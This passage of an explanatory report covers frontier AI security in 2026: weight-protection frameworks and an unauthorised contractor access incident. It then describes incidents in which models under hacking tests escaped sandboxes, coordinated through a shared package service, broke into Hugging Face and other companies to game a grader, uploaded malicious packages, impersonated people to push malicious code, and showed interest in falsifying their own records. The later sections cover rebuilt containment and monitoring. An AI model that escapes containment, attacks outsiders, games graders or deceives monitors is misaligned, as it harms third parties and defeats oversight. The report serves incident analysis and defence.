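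Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a critical threshold for weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. xAI says in its framework that its security is sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. The framework relies more than most on numerical thresholds, but these concern model behaviour rather than security. One allows xAI to deploy a system if it lies less than half the time in a test of honesty under pressure.

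All twelve companies promise some kind of internal or external oversight. For weight security, that oversight comes mostly from each company's own staff and auditors it hires.

### Do the plans match the threat?

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from spring 2026, puts the security of frontier developers at roughly RAND's SL3 and argues that this is too low for their most dangerous internal models. These include versions that don't refuse requests and models that researchers have trained to misbehave. The essay recommends that developers protect such models against at least RAND's OC4 attackers, a class that includes many state-sponsored groups.

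It credits OpenAI with accepting that an unreleased model may need extra security, but calls the details "either vague or missing entirely". It also points out a gap in the if-then approach. If a company never tests a variant it built for a small research project, nothing triggers the stricter safeguards, however dangerous the variant is.

Anthropic has defended leaving out detail. It found the fixed lists of controls in earlier versions of its policy "overly rigid", and it redacts some security plans to avoid helping attackers. These reasons justify keeping some measures flexible or secret, but not publishing a framework that names no attackers. Anthropic's own documents name attackers, and a thief gains little from learning that a company is trying to stop crime syndicates.

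A more serious criticism is that Anthropic has weakened its promises. Under the policy in force in 2025, it committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. A future security level was also supposed to stop theft by states. Version 3, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends to the industry. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" now appears only among the recommendations, for models that can replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. The company says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

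Anthropic replies that one careful developer can't make the world safe, because if it paused to improve its security while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

For weight security, this argument depends on how close the competitors are. If three companies have equally good models, a thief will target the least protected one, so much stronger security at the other two achieves little. If one company is clearly ahead, its security matters a great deal because only its weights offer the new abilities. Anthropic's policy partly reflects this. The company promises that if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

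Anthropic also changed one of the triggers in May 2026. The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons had required a model that could "significantly help" attackers, and it now requires one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic said the new wording better reflected the threat. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged in August that its models might give relevant attackers significant help, but found that they did not meet the new threshold. The SL4 recommendation for models that meet the threshold therefore did not yet apply.

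Anthropic may also need stronger security before its planned improvements are finished. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, the point at which it recommends SL4. By 1 July 2027, it aims to complete "a strong majority" of the improvements planned in a major hardening of its internal systems. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

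By October, Anthropic was more optimistic. It had built prototypes of isolated environments to measure how much they would slow its staff, and planned to run some models in them soon. It had postponed the matching physical security in favour of other work. It also aims, by January 2027, to record all critical AI development and have AI search the records for signs of theft or sabotage. Monitoring already covered most internal use of its frontier agents by the end of August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

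Outside checks remain limited. Anthropic must commission an external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. The reviewers then see an almost unredacted text and publish their comments. A separate review checks roughly once a year whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its security works. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request an external review, but The Next Web reported that it had not done so by mid-August 2026.

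### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

In April 2026, unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which the company had offered only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. According to The Next Web, which based its account on Anthropic's August risk report, a few contractors at data-labelling firms, which rate and correct a model's answers, exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. They used several models for purposes outside their assigned work.

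The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it exposed Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights, reached customer data or broke into the company's core networks.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions a reported breach that month, in which a group of users used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. This is probably the same incident, although neither source links the two.

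Access to a model is very different from theft of its weights. The contractors could send requests and read the answers, but the model stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled. They couldn't retrain it or give it to others, and they lost access when the company closed the route they had used, whereas someone who had stolen the weights would still have them.

While the access lasted, though, the contractors had part of what makes stolen weights dangerous, because the biological filters were off. Anthropic's quick response is reassuring, but the company hadn't noticed the problem itself. The controls described above would have helped little, since they protect the weight file and the computers around it, and nobody copied the file. Closer checks on contractors and on how they used their access would have been more useful.

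Anthropic had a larger problem with the same contractor platforms. From May 2025 to April 2026, an internal setting switched off the biological filters and the recording of flagged conversations. About 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic conceded that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the contracting firms. Getting hired might have been an easier way to reach an unfiltered model than stealing the weights. Anthropic later used an AI model to search the conversations, had staff read the most suspicious ones that deliberate safety testing did not explain, and found no clear misuse.

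The Mythos Preview incident does not seem to meet any of SB 53's definitions of a critical safety incident, because nobody obtained the weights and no one is known to have been hurt. But the security commitment in the EU's code covers unauthorised access as well as theft, so the AI Office could ask whether Anthropic's controls on contractors were adequate.

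## July 2026: models under test reach and attack outside systems

In the Mythos Preview incident, Anthropic had failed to keep people away from a model. The incidents reported three months later were failures to contain models during tests of hacking ability. Between 21 July and 5 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Meta each disclosed that models under test had attacked people or computers that had nothing to do with the test.

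### The test OpenAI thought it was running

In each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, an agent has to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a hidden string of characters that proves it got in. In July OpenAI ran these tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and on a research model of similar size that was trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few employees used the research model, and OpenAI never planned to release it. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the research model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack that followed. The three investigators, from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records.

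The agents lacked three safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products: the usual filters on hacking, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions before they run.

The remaining safeguard was the sandbox, the test environment that OpenAI (2026) called "highly isolated" in its first public statement. Each run had its own container, a closed-off workspace on a larger machine, and separate network controls blocked direct connections to the internet. OpenAI also meant to keep the agents from contacting one another.

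The exception was the internal service that supplied software packages, a program called Artifactory made by the software company JFrog. The sandboxes needed access to it, and it needed internet access to fetch the packages. Many research jobs shared it and used the same credentials. A very large number of separate sandboxes therefore relied on one program that OpenAI had not written and that, as far as Wijk and colleagues understood, JFrog had not designed to keep users apart.

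### Warnings from May to early July

Agents had been misusing Artifactory for months. On 8 May, during a training run, one of them received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it relied on Google Drive links the agent couldn't open. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but left a file there. Four days later another agent, which also lacked a file it needed, left a note there that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By 13 May other agents had found such notes and begun to write their own, and the files became an improvised message board.

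On 26 May, agents reached the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. A month later, agents in tests could still use the same service with the same shared login.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a scan of the research network triggered a monitoring alert. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

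In almost any other setting, a security team would treat this behaviour as a break-in. It is harder to interpret in a hacking test, because the agents are supposed to attack something, and that may explain the advice. But the agents' assigned targets did not include OpenAI's own package service.

The run went on for another week. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and it went down. While restoring it, responders found an account that the agents had created for themselves and other signs that they controlled the program. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, built a new copy, removed the shared login from new research jobs and reported the flaw to JFrog. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

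OpenAI had fixed the flaw it knew about, but the new copy of Artifactory still stood between the sandboxes and the internet. Arnold and Llerena had asked whether similar incidents had happened before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's August report shows that they had, and in it OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

### From the first outside access to disclosure

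Agents regained access to the public internet a few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July by exploiting a flaw in Artifactory that was unknown at the time.

That evening a new message board appeared. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the board over the following days, according to Wijk and colleagues. One agent acted as coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. On 10 July another agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them for the others.

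The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July and were running their own commands there that afternoon. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of linked machines). About 700 agents took part. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

Hugging Face did not know who the attacker was. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an autonomous system of AI agents running on an unidentified model. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

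On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later another alert showed that agents were now attacking OpenAI's research systems, where they read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from an internal store. OpenAI began to stop the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that two of the credentials matched ones its attacker had taken. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July.

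OpenAI connected its test with the attack 12 days after the first outside access and 23 days after the June alert. Its first statement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face had stopped the attack six days before the alert that led to this discovery.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat. According to the timeline, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host the test's solutions and set out to steal them. OpenAI gave much the same explanation.

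Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated grader would check whether they had used the intended flaw, so they didn't simply submit the flag. They spent days looking for a way to fool the grader, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the grader worked.

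OpenAI had never implemented the check. Hundreds of agents attacked a company in order to get around an obstacle that did not exist.

Most agents on the message board had tasks they probably couldn't solve honestly. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Allowing for the size of the two groups, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. Test designers can remove broken tasks, but they can hardly avoid these pressures entirely, because a serious hacking test includes difficult tasks and gives the model plenty of time.

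### The harm and its limits

The agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process data sets for Hugging Face. They took credentials for its cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to the company's private code, but the change never went into use. Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace its credentials.

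Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and data sets on its platform, and confirmed that its published software was clean. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the only customer material the agents reached was solutions to ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym, in five data sets. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

In the same attack, the agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They stored data in one, relayed traffic through another, and only read the contents of the other two. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, but did not break into Modal's own platform.

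The harm stayed small largely because the agents were looking for test material. Many companies download models from Hugging Face, so a criminal with the same credentials could probably have done much more damage.

When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attacker's logs with commercial AI models, the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. OpenAI had switched such filters off for the agents that carried out the attack, so the investigators faced a restriction that those agents did not. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights that it could run on its own machines.

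### Anthropic's review of its own tests

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began to search its records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By 24 July, the company had identified three incidents, which involved six of these runs. The earliest dated from April.

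All three took place in test environments belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluation firm. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and neither knew that the machines were connected to the live internet. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

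**Claude Opus 4.7** had to attack a made-up company whose name matched a real website. In four runs it had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company online and broke in. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to a later assessment by Anthropic, it also deleted records. In all four runs it continued after writing in its reasoning that the company was real.

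**Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public registry most programmers use to install Python software. To create an account, it needed an email address, and to get one it needed a phone number. It tried to obtain money to pay for a number, and when that failed it found a free email provider. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a scanner at a security company, and Claude used credentials from the scanner to get further into the company's systems.

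**An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic tried to contact all three organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it reached had detected the intrusion.

The first search had missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for METR. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as severe.

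### An isolation that failed and one that was never there

OpenAI's models found a way through a barrier the company had built, while Anthropic's models needed no special skill to get out because the barrier Anthropic relied on did not exist. Once online, Anthropic's models used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, so a much less capable model could have caused some of the same harm.

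The failures also differ in how easy they were to find beforehand. Anthropic conceded that checking every possible internet connection before the tests, or watching the logs during them, would have helped reveal the mistake. For the machines with a direct connection, trying to open a web page would probably have been enough. OpenAI would have learned nothing from that check, because its sandboxes had no direct access. It needed to ask what a skilled attacker could do with the one service the sandboxes could reach, which its own agents had shown several times by July.

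Security Affairs' *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing* warns that treating the two problems as one leads to wrong conclusions about what to fix. A stronger sandbox would not help if the company forgets to disconnect it, and better checklists would do little to stop a model that can find unknown flaws.

In AISI's case, by contrast, the agents used internet access that the institute had deliberately given them. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models in late July. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

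The most serious of these actions targeted an open-source project, to which one agent tried to add malicious code. The agent looked into the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases human vigilance had only narrowly prevented it.

According to OpenAI, the exercise's instructions named the networks the agents could attack and some systems that were out of scope. They did not specify how the agents could and could not use the internet. AISI had accepted the risk of open access with earlier, weaker models and admitted that it had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Its security staff noticed the activity on 28 July, when data left a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from, and shut down all the runs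 within an hour.

On 5 August Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had attacked an outside organisation during a hacking test. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the model had behaved much as other companies' models had, and promised a full account. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed the incident to a configuration error. Jyoti Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cited people familiar with the matter who said that the model had changed the victim's internal systems and that Meta had been working with Irregular. US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta to ask how it contains its models, detects anomalies and decides to reduce safeguards during tests.

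| Who ran the test | Models | How they reached the internet | Most serious known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research model, GPT-5.6 Sol | Exploited a flaw in a shared service | Administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | Four Claude models | The machines were connected by mistake | Stolen credentials and data, deleted records |
| AISI | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI allowed it | Failed attempt to plant malicious code |
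| Meta, reportedly with Irregular | Muse Spark 1.1 | Configuration error | Changes to a company's internal systems |

Irregular was involved in several of the cases, which matters for security because one vendor's mistake can affect many developers. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* repeats the outlet's earlier description of the pattern as "three breaches, three labs, one vendor". A developer that outsources its tests also relies on the vendor's network settings.

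### Containment or alignment

People disagree about whether these were failures of containment or of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers want.

Anthropic at first attributed its incidents to poor containment. In July it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and settings around a model. Claude had been told to attack and that nothing it could reach was real, so it treated real systems as part of the exercise. The Next Web likewise sees a fault in the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate model failures.

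After a closer look, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now sees two kinds of misalignment in the incidents. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when that could cause harm.

The best evidence for the new view comes from experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and edited what they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A model that had simply been misled should have changed its behaviour sooner. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding history were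 also much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

Opus 4.7 did better in one respect, going ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised it.

The experiments also weakened Anthropic's most reassuring finding, reported in July, that its newest model stopped by itself once it realised the target was real. When Anthropic restarted that run, the model usually continued its attack, so the original outcome may have been luck.

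The case for misalignment is even stronger for OpenAI's agents. Nobody had told them that the internet was a simulation. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined in anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help other agents. At least a fifth of the agents studied also showed interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% did so in small trials. Their reasoning suggested that they wanted to deceive the automated grader rather than human staff.

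OpenAI describes the behaviour as misaligned, but also as an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, long runs and messages from other agents. Its review of the training records casts a little doubt on the outlier description. In training, models had sometimes earned rewards for getting around the limits of their environment, and such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

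In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), security specialist Bruce Schneier calls what AISI saw "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way its owner did not want. The comparison fits AISI's explanation that the agent was pursuing the task it had been given and was never told to deceive anyone. AISI has not taken a side on what the agents understood and calls the evidence mixed.

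The two readings are compatible, because containment determined whether the models could reach outsiders and alignment determined what they did once they could. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and that seems right. OpenAI can't make the same claim, because its environment was set up largely as intended and the models still broke out. As models get better at finding flaws, testers have to rely more on alignment to keep the models from exploiting them.

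Developers cannot rely on that yet. In simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident, the original model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time. OpenAI found that giving its models the standing instructions and software from its coding product cut the rate of attacks on out-of-scope systems by more than 99%. This change is easy to make, but the experiments were preliminary, and even a low rate matters in a run with tens of thousands of agents.

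The choice of interpretation affects which controls a developer should add, and it later affected the argument over which legal duties applied. AISI's practical conclusion for people who build tests was that good containment should work whether or not the model tests its limits.

### How often this happens

These reports show that models from at least three developers have carried out such attacks, and that a test can go wrong in several ways. The admissions are credible because they embarrassed the companies that made them, and because outside evidence supports several of them. For example, Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own logs before it knew who was responsible.

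None of the reports gives a usable rate. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, but this figure mostly reflects how often a test machine had a working internet connection, so it is a poor measure of what a model does when it has one. AISI's numbers come closer to measuring that. If each run used one model, Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

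AISI reported in July that every model it had tested on hacking tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to Axios. Most cheating harms nobody outside the test, so this finding doesn't show how often models attack third parties. But it does suggest that the tendency to cheat that led to the July attack is not unique to OpenAI's models.

Cases also become known only if somebody looks for them. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts because OpenAI had disclosed an attack, and OpenAI made the connection after Hugging Face had published an account of an attack. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. A developer that has reported no cases may have safer tests, or may not have searched its transcripts.

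The companies also control much of the evidence. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, although they said the report disclosed every cut that was important to their conclusions. Their remit did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. They had so much material that they relied on AI agents to read most of it, using GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught them. They also wrote that, while editing, they were aware that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

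## July to October 2026: how developers rebuilt their testing environments

OpenAI began rebuilding its testing environment on 20 July, the day it linked its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. It blocked ExploitGym from running, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. It moved its research sandboxes onto small virtual machines, at first with no outgoing network access, and removed Artifactory, the package service through which the agents had got out. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack.

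Few tests can run for long under those conditions. OpenAI's August technical report sets out a longer-term action plan. It assumes that an attacker may take over any single workload, service or machine, perhaps through a flaw not yet discovered, and is meant to stop the attacker from reaching everything else from there.

### What a secure testing environment contains

In July each test run had its own container. Containers on one machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the kernel can reach the machine underneath, as The Stack explained. On 19 July agents inside OpenAI did this with a recent, publicly documented flaw in Linux, taking control of the underlying machine and then moving through connected systems. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own kernel, and the processor helps to isolate it from its host,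 so an agent that compromises that kernel still needs another flaw to reach the host. OpenAI now requires sandboxes based on virtual machines for all high-risk or untrusted model code.

The old sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a service that did. OpenAI's new rule therefore bans both direct and "transitive" access for high-risk work, meaning access through an intermediary. These workloads may use only a cached internet service, and only for workflows that need it. Other research may use the same service, including to fetch live pages, if OpenAI approves the case. OpenAI has reason to be strict about this service, because in May agents used an earlier one, WebCache, and other people's exposed login tokens to set up a relay on Hugging Face.

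High-risk workloads also sit behind two layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster of machines. On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that held its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls still blocked it, and it got out only by going through Artifactory. An outer layer can therefore hold even when an agent controls everything inside the inner one, provided the agent can't change the outer layer's settings. On 19 July agents with administrator rights changed those settings, creating public entry points to OpenAI's cloud network. OpenAI has since added controls intended to stop any workload from changing its own network boundary.

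The supporting services need as much protection as the sandbox. After the outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the flaws it knew about, but agents found another way through the rebuilt Artifactory within two days. Removing the service was a more reliable fix. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that remain.

Files left over from earlier runs are also a danger. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, and used it to make themselves administrators again. If OpenAI had rebuilt the environment from scratch for each run, the key material would not have been there.

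The plan covers two kinds of monitoring. The first checks machines and networks for unusual logins, traffic and administrator actions. OpenAI is adding tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate program needs to access. The second checks a model's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. Before the attack, OpenAI used the second kind on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on the hacking tests that went wrong.

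OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor of this second kind flags something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone day or night. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, the on-call staff investigated an alert and let the run continue, which was then the default. The new rule makes pausing the default.

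In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had already used its findings about the attack to make its monitors better at recognising such behaviour, so the next incident will be a harder test. In October, OpenAI described testing its monitors against recorded and simulated incidents, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

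Even an alert that works perfectly may come too late. On 11 July the agents obtained the first confidential data from Hugging Face's servers three minutes after uploading the file that made this possible, and 26 minutes later they had shared the stolen credentials with one another. With half an hour to decide, people can limit such an attack but can't prevent its first stage.

OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before July, but a sandbox that passes a test can become insecure later if somebody changes a setting or several individually harmless changes combine to create a gap. The plan therefore calls for OpenAI's own models to run regular automated attacks on the environment. A routine scan might have caught the publicly documented Linux flaw, but finding the unknown flaws in Artifactory would have required a real attempt to break in.

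The last component is a way to stop a test quickly and completely. OpenAI reported on 23 July, four days after the alert, that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but six days later it found another version still running. It wants a tool that can halt tests across the company by type of workload, agent or task. The people using the tool also need to know that they are allowed to stop a test, and early signs like those in May have to reach them. OpenAI is writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, who has to respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

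### What OpenAI had finished by late August

OpenAI listed most of these controls under the heading "Changes made", although its own wording shows that it was still developing several of them.

| Control | In force | Under way or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of code | Virtual machines required for high-risk and untrusted model code | Wider use of more isolated sandboxes |
| Internet access | Ban on direct and indirect access for high-risk work | Narrower outgoing access for other research |
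| Network layers | Separate controls at the sandbox and around the cluster | Fewer alternative paths through shared services and cloud links |
| Supporting services | No Artifactory in the sandbox system | Isolation, restriction or replacement of the other services |
| Monitoring of machines and networks | Alerts on attempts to get around network limits | A common baseline, more sensors, tripwires |
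| Monitoring of reasoning | Required in training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Every workload in which a model has tools |
| Security testing | First assessments by existing teams | Continuous attacks by AI models |
| Stopping a test | Staff on call who can end experiments | A company-wide stopping tool; automatic shutdown if nobody answers a page |
| Escalation | Automatic alerts to researchers and security engineers | Severity levels, named teams and clear decision rights |

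OpenAI's blog post of the same day uses more cautious language for one row. The technical report states that high-risk code must run in virtual machines, whereas in the post OpenAI says it is "implementing" more isolated sandboxes. Most likely, OpenAI had set the requirement first and was still rolling it out.

### Why the layers must be independent

A layer adds protection only if it can hold after the others have failed, the test RAND set for the layers around stored weights. If three layers each fail against one attack in ten, and their failures are independent, only one attack in a thousand gets through. If all three depend on one shared service and fail whenever it does, about one attack in ten gets through. An escape from the environment is then a hundred times as likely, even though it still has three layers.

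Most real systems fall between these extremes, and a small shared weakness can cause most of the cases in which every layer fails. Suppose three layers each fail against one attack in ten. A service they all rely on fails against one attack in a hundred, and each layer's own faults account for the rest of its failures. All three layers then fail together against about 1.1% of attacks. The shared service accounts for 1 percentage point of that, and separate faults that happen to coincide account for less than 0.1 percentage points. Adding a fourth layer that relies on the same service lowers the total only to about 1.0%. Removing the shared service instead lowers it to less than 0.1%.

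These numbers are invented, but Artifactory was in roughly this position in July. OpenAI meant to isolate agents from the internet, from one another and from the rest of its research network, but the agents used Artifactory to get past all three barriers.

The calculation also assumes a single attempt, but OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents. If a thousand agents each make one attempt against layers that all fail together one time in a thousand, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. In practice the risk would be higher, since in July an agent that found a way through told the others. OpenAI also wants extra protection for the controls, because a model may attack the firewall or the monitor directly.

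### Anthropic and its outside evaluators

Anthropic said it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the testing environment, and had no other safeguard when that configuration was wrong. It paused outside evaluators' hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own hacking tests.

Before it restarted its own tests, it built a classifier that looks for a model aggressively probing its environment, trying to escape, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This avoids the delay in OpenAI's alerts, which leave the decision to staff. The classifier probably raises some false alarms, since hacking tests require the model to probe systems.

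Anthropic also moved its high-risk hacking sandboxes to stronger isolation and had unreleased models look for weaknesses in it. A review of recent internal tests found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources. It also found that models had used several misconfigurations, but none of these led to a break-in outside the sandbox. The kind of mistake behind the July disclosures had therefore also occurred in Anthropic's own environments, with less serious results, and the company was still correcting it at the end of August.

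Anthropic had to modify the classifier for use in training, because if a monitor affects a model's rewards, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of avoiding the behaviour. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk training environments still needed manual review or a newer classifier.

Anthropic had already begun tightening its security in April, blocking all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, retiring shared internal services and strengthening the isolated environments in which its workloads run. It concedes that this work did not cover evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all".

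Anthropic has now asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices that Anthropic also follows. By default, tests run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. Evaluators verify this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first have to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run in which the model leaves its assigned scope.

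The model under test should also help check the sandbox. It first examines the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, there is no internet access, and the exercise ideally takes place inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends running this exercise at length because some evaluations consist of thousands of runs. A failed attempt shows only that this model found no way out in the time it had.

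Two of the practices concern the task itself. Evaluators should confirm that each challenge has a solution, because agents that can't finish a task often look for other routes. Prompts should also state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the environment is misconfigured, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of a simulation.

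Irregular, the evaluation firm involved in Anthropic's three July cases, has also made changes. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that a similar misconfiguration had given its models internet access during tests at Irregular, and that the firm had since added safeguards. Irregular traced the incidents its customers disclosed to one fault in a single evaluation scenario. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that the firm has also worked on documenting how environments are set up, sharing forensic evidence and rechecking the environments.

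The SC Media commentary points to a gap that these repairs leave open. An evaluator may discover months later that an environment was misconfigured, and its customers will want to know whether their own tests ran on it. The commentary proposes that every evaluation leave a "receipt", based on the record that software companies keep of each change, which shows the version, the configuration, who approved it and what changed. A developer could then look up the affected runs instead of searching through every transcript.

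### Guidance from governments

AISI had stopped its highest-risk hacking tests after its own agents attacked outsiders. It committed to three changes before restarting them. Staff would have to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. New real-time monitoring would be able to block actions during an evaluation, whereas in July general network monitoring had detected the problem only afterwards. AISI would also redesign the evaluations, including checks that agents could solve each task by the intended route.

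According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI had made all three changes by the beginning of October, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and was able to resume most of its evaluation work. AISI regards these changes as the first phase of a longer effort.

AISI had built its own sandboxing software, which *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes, and no agent broke out of the July sandbox. But people still have to choose the limits that good software enforces on an agent.

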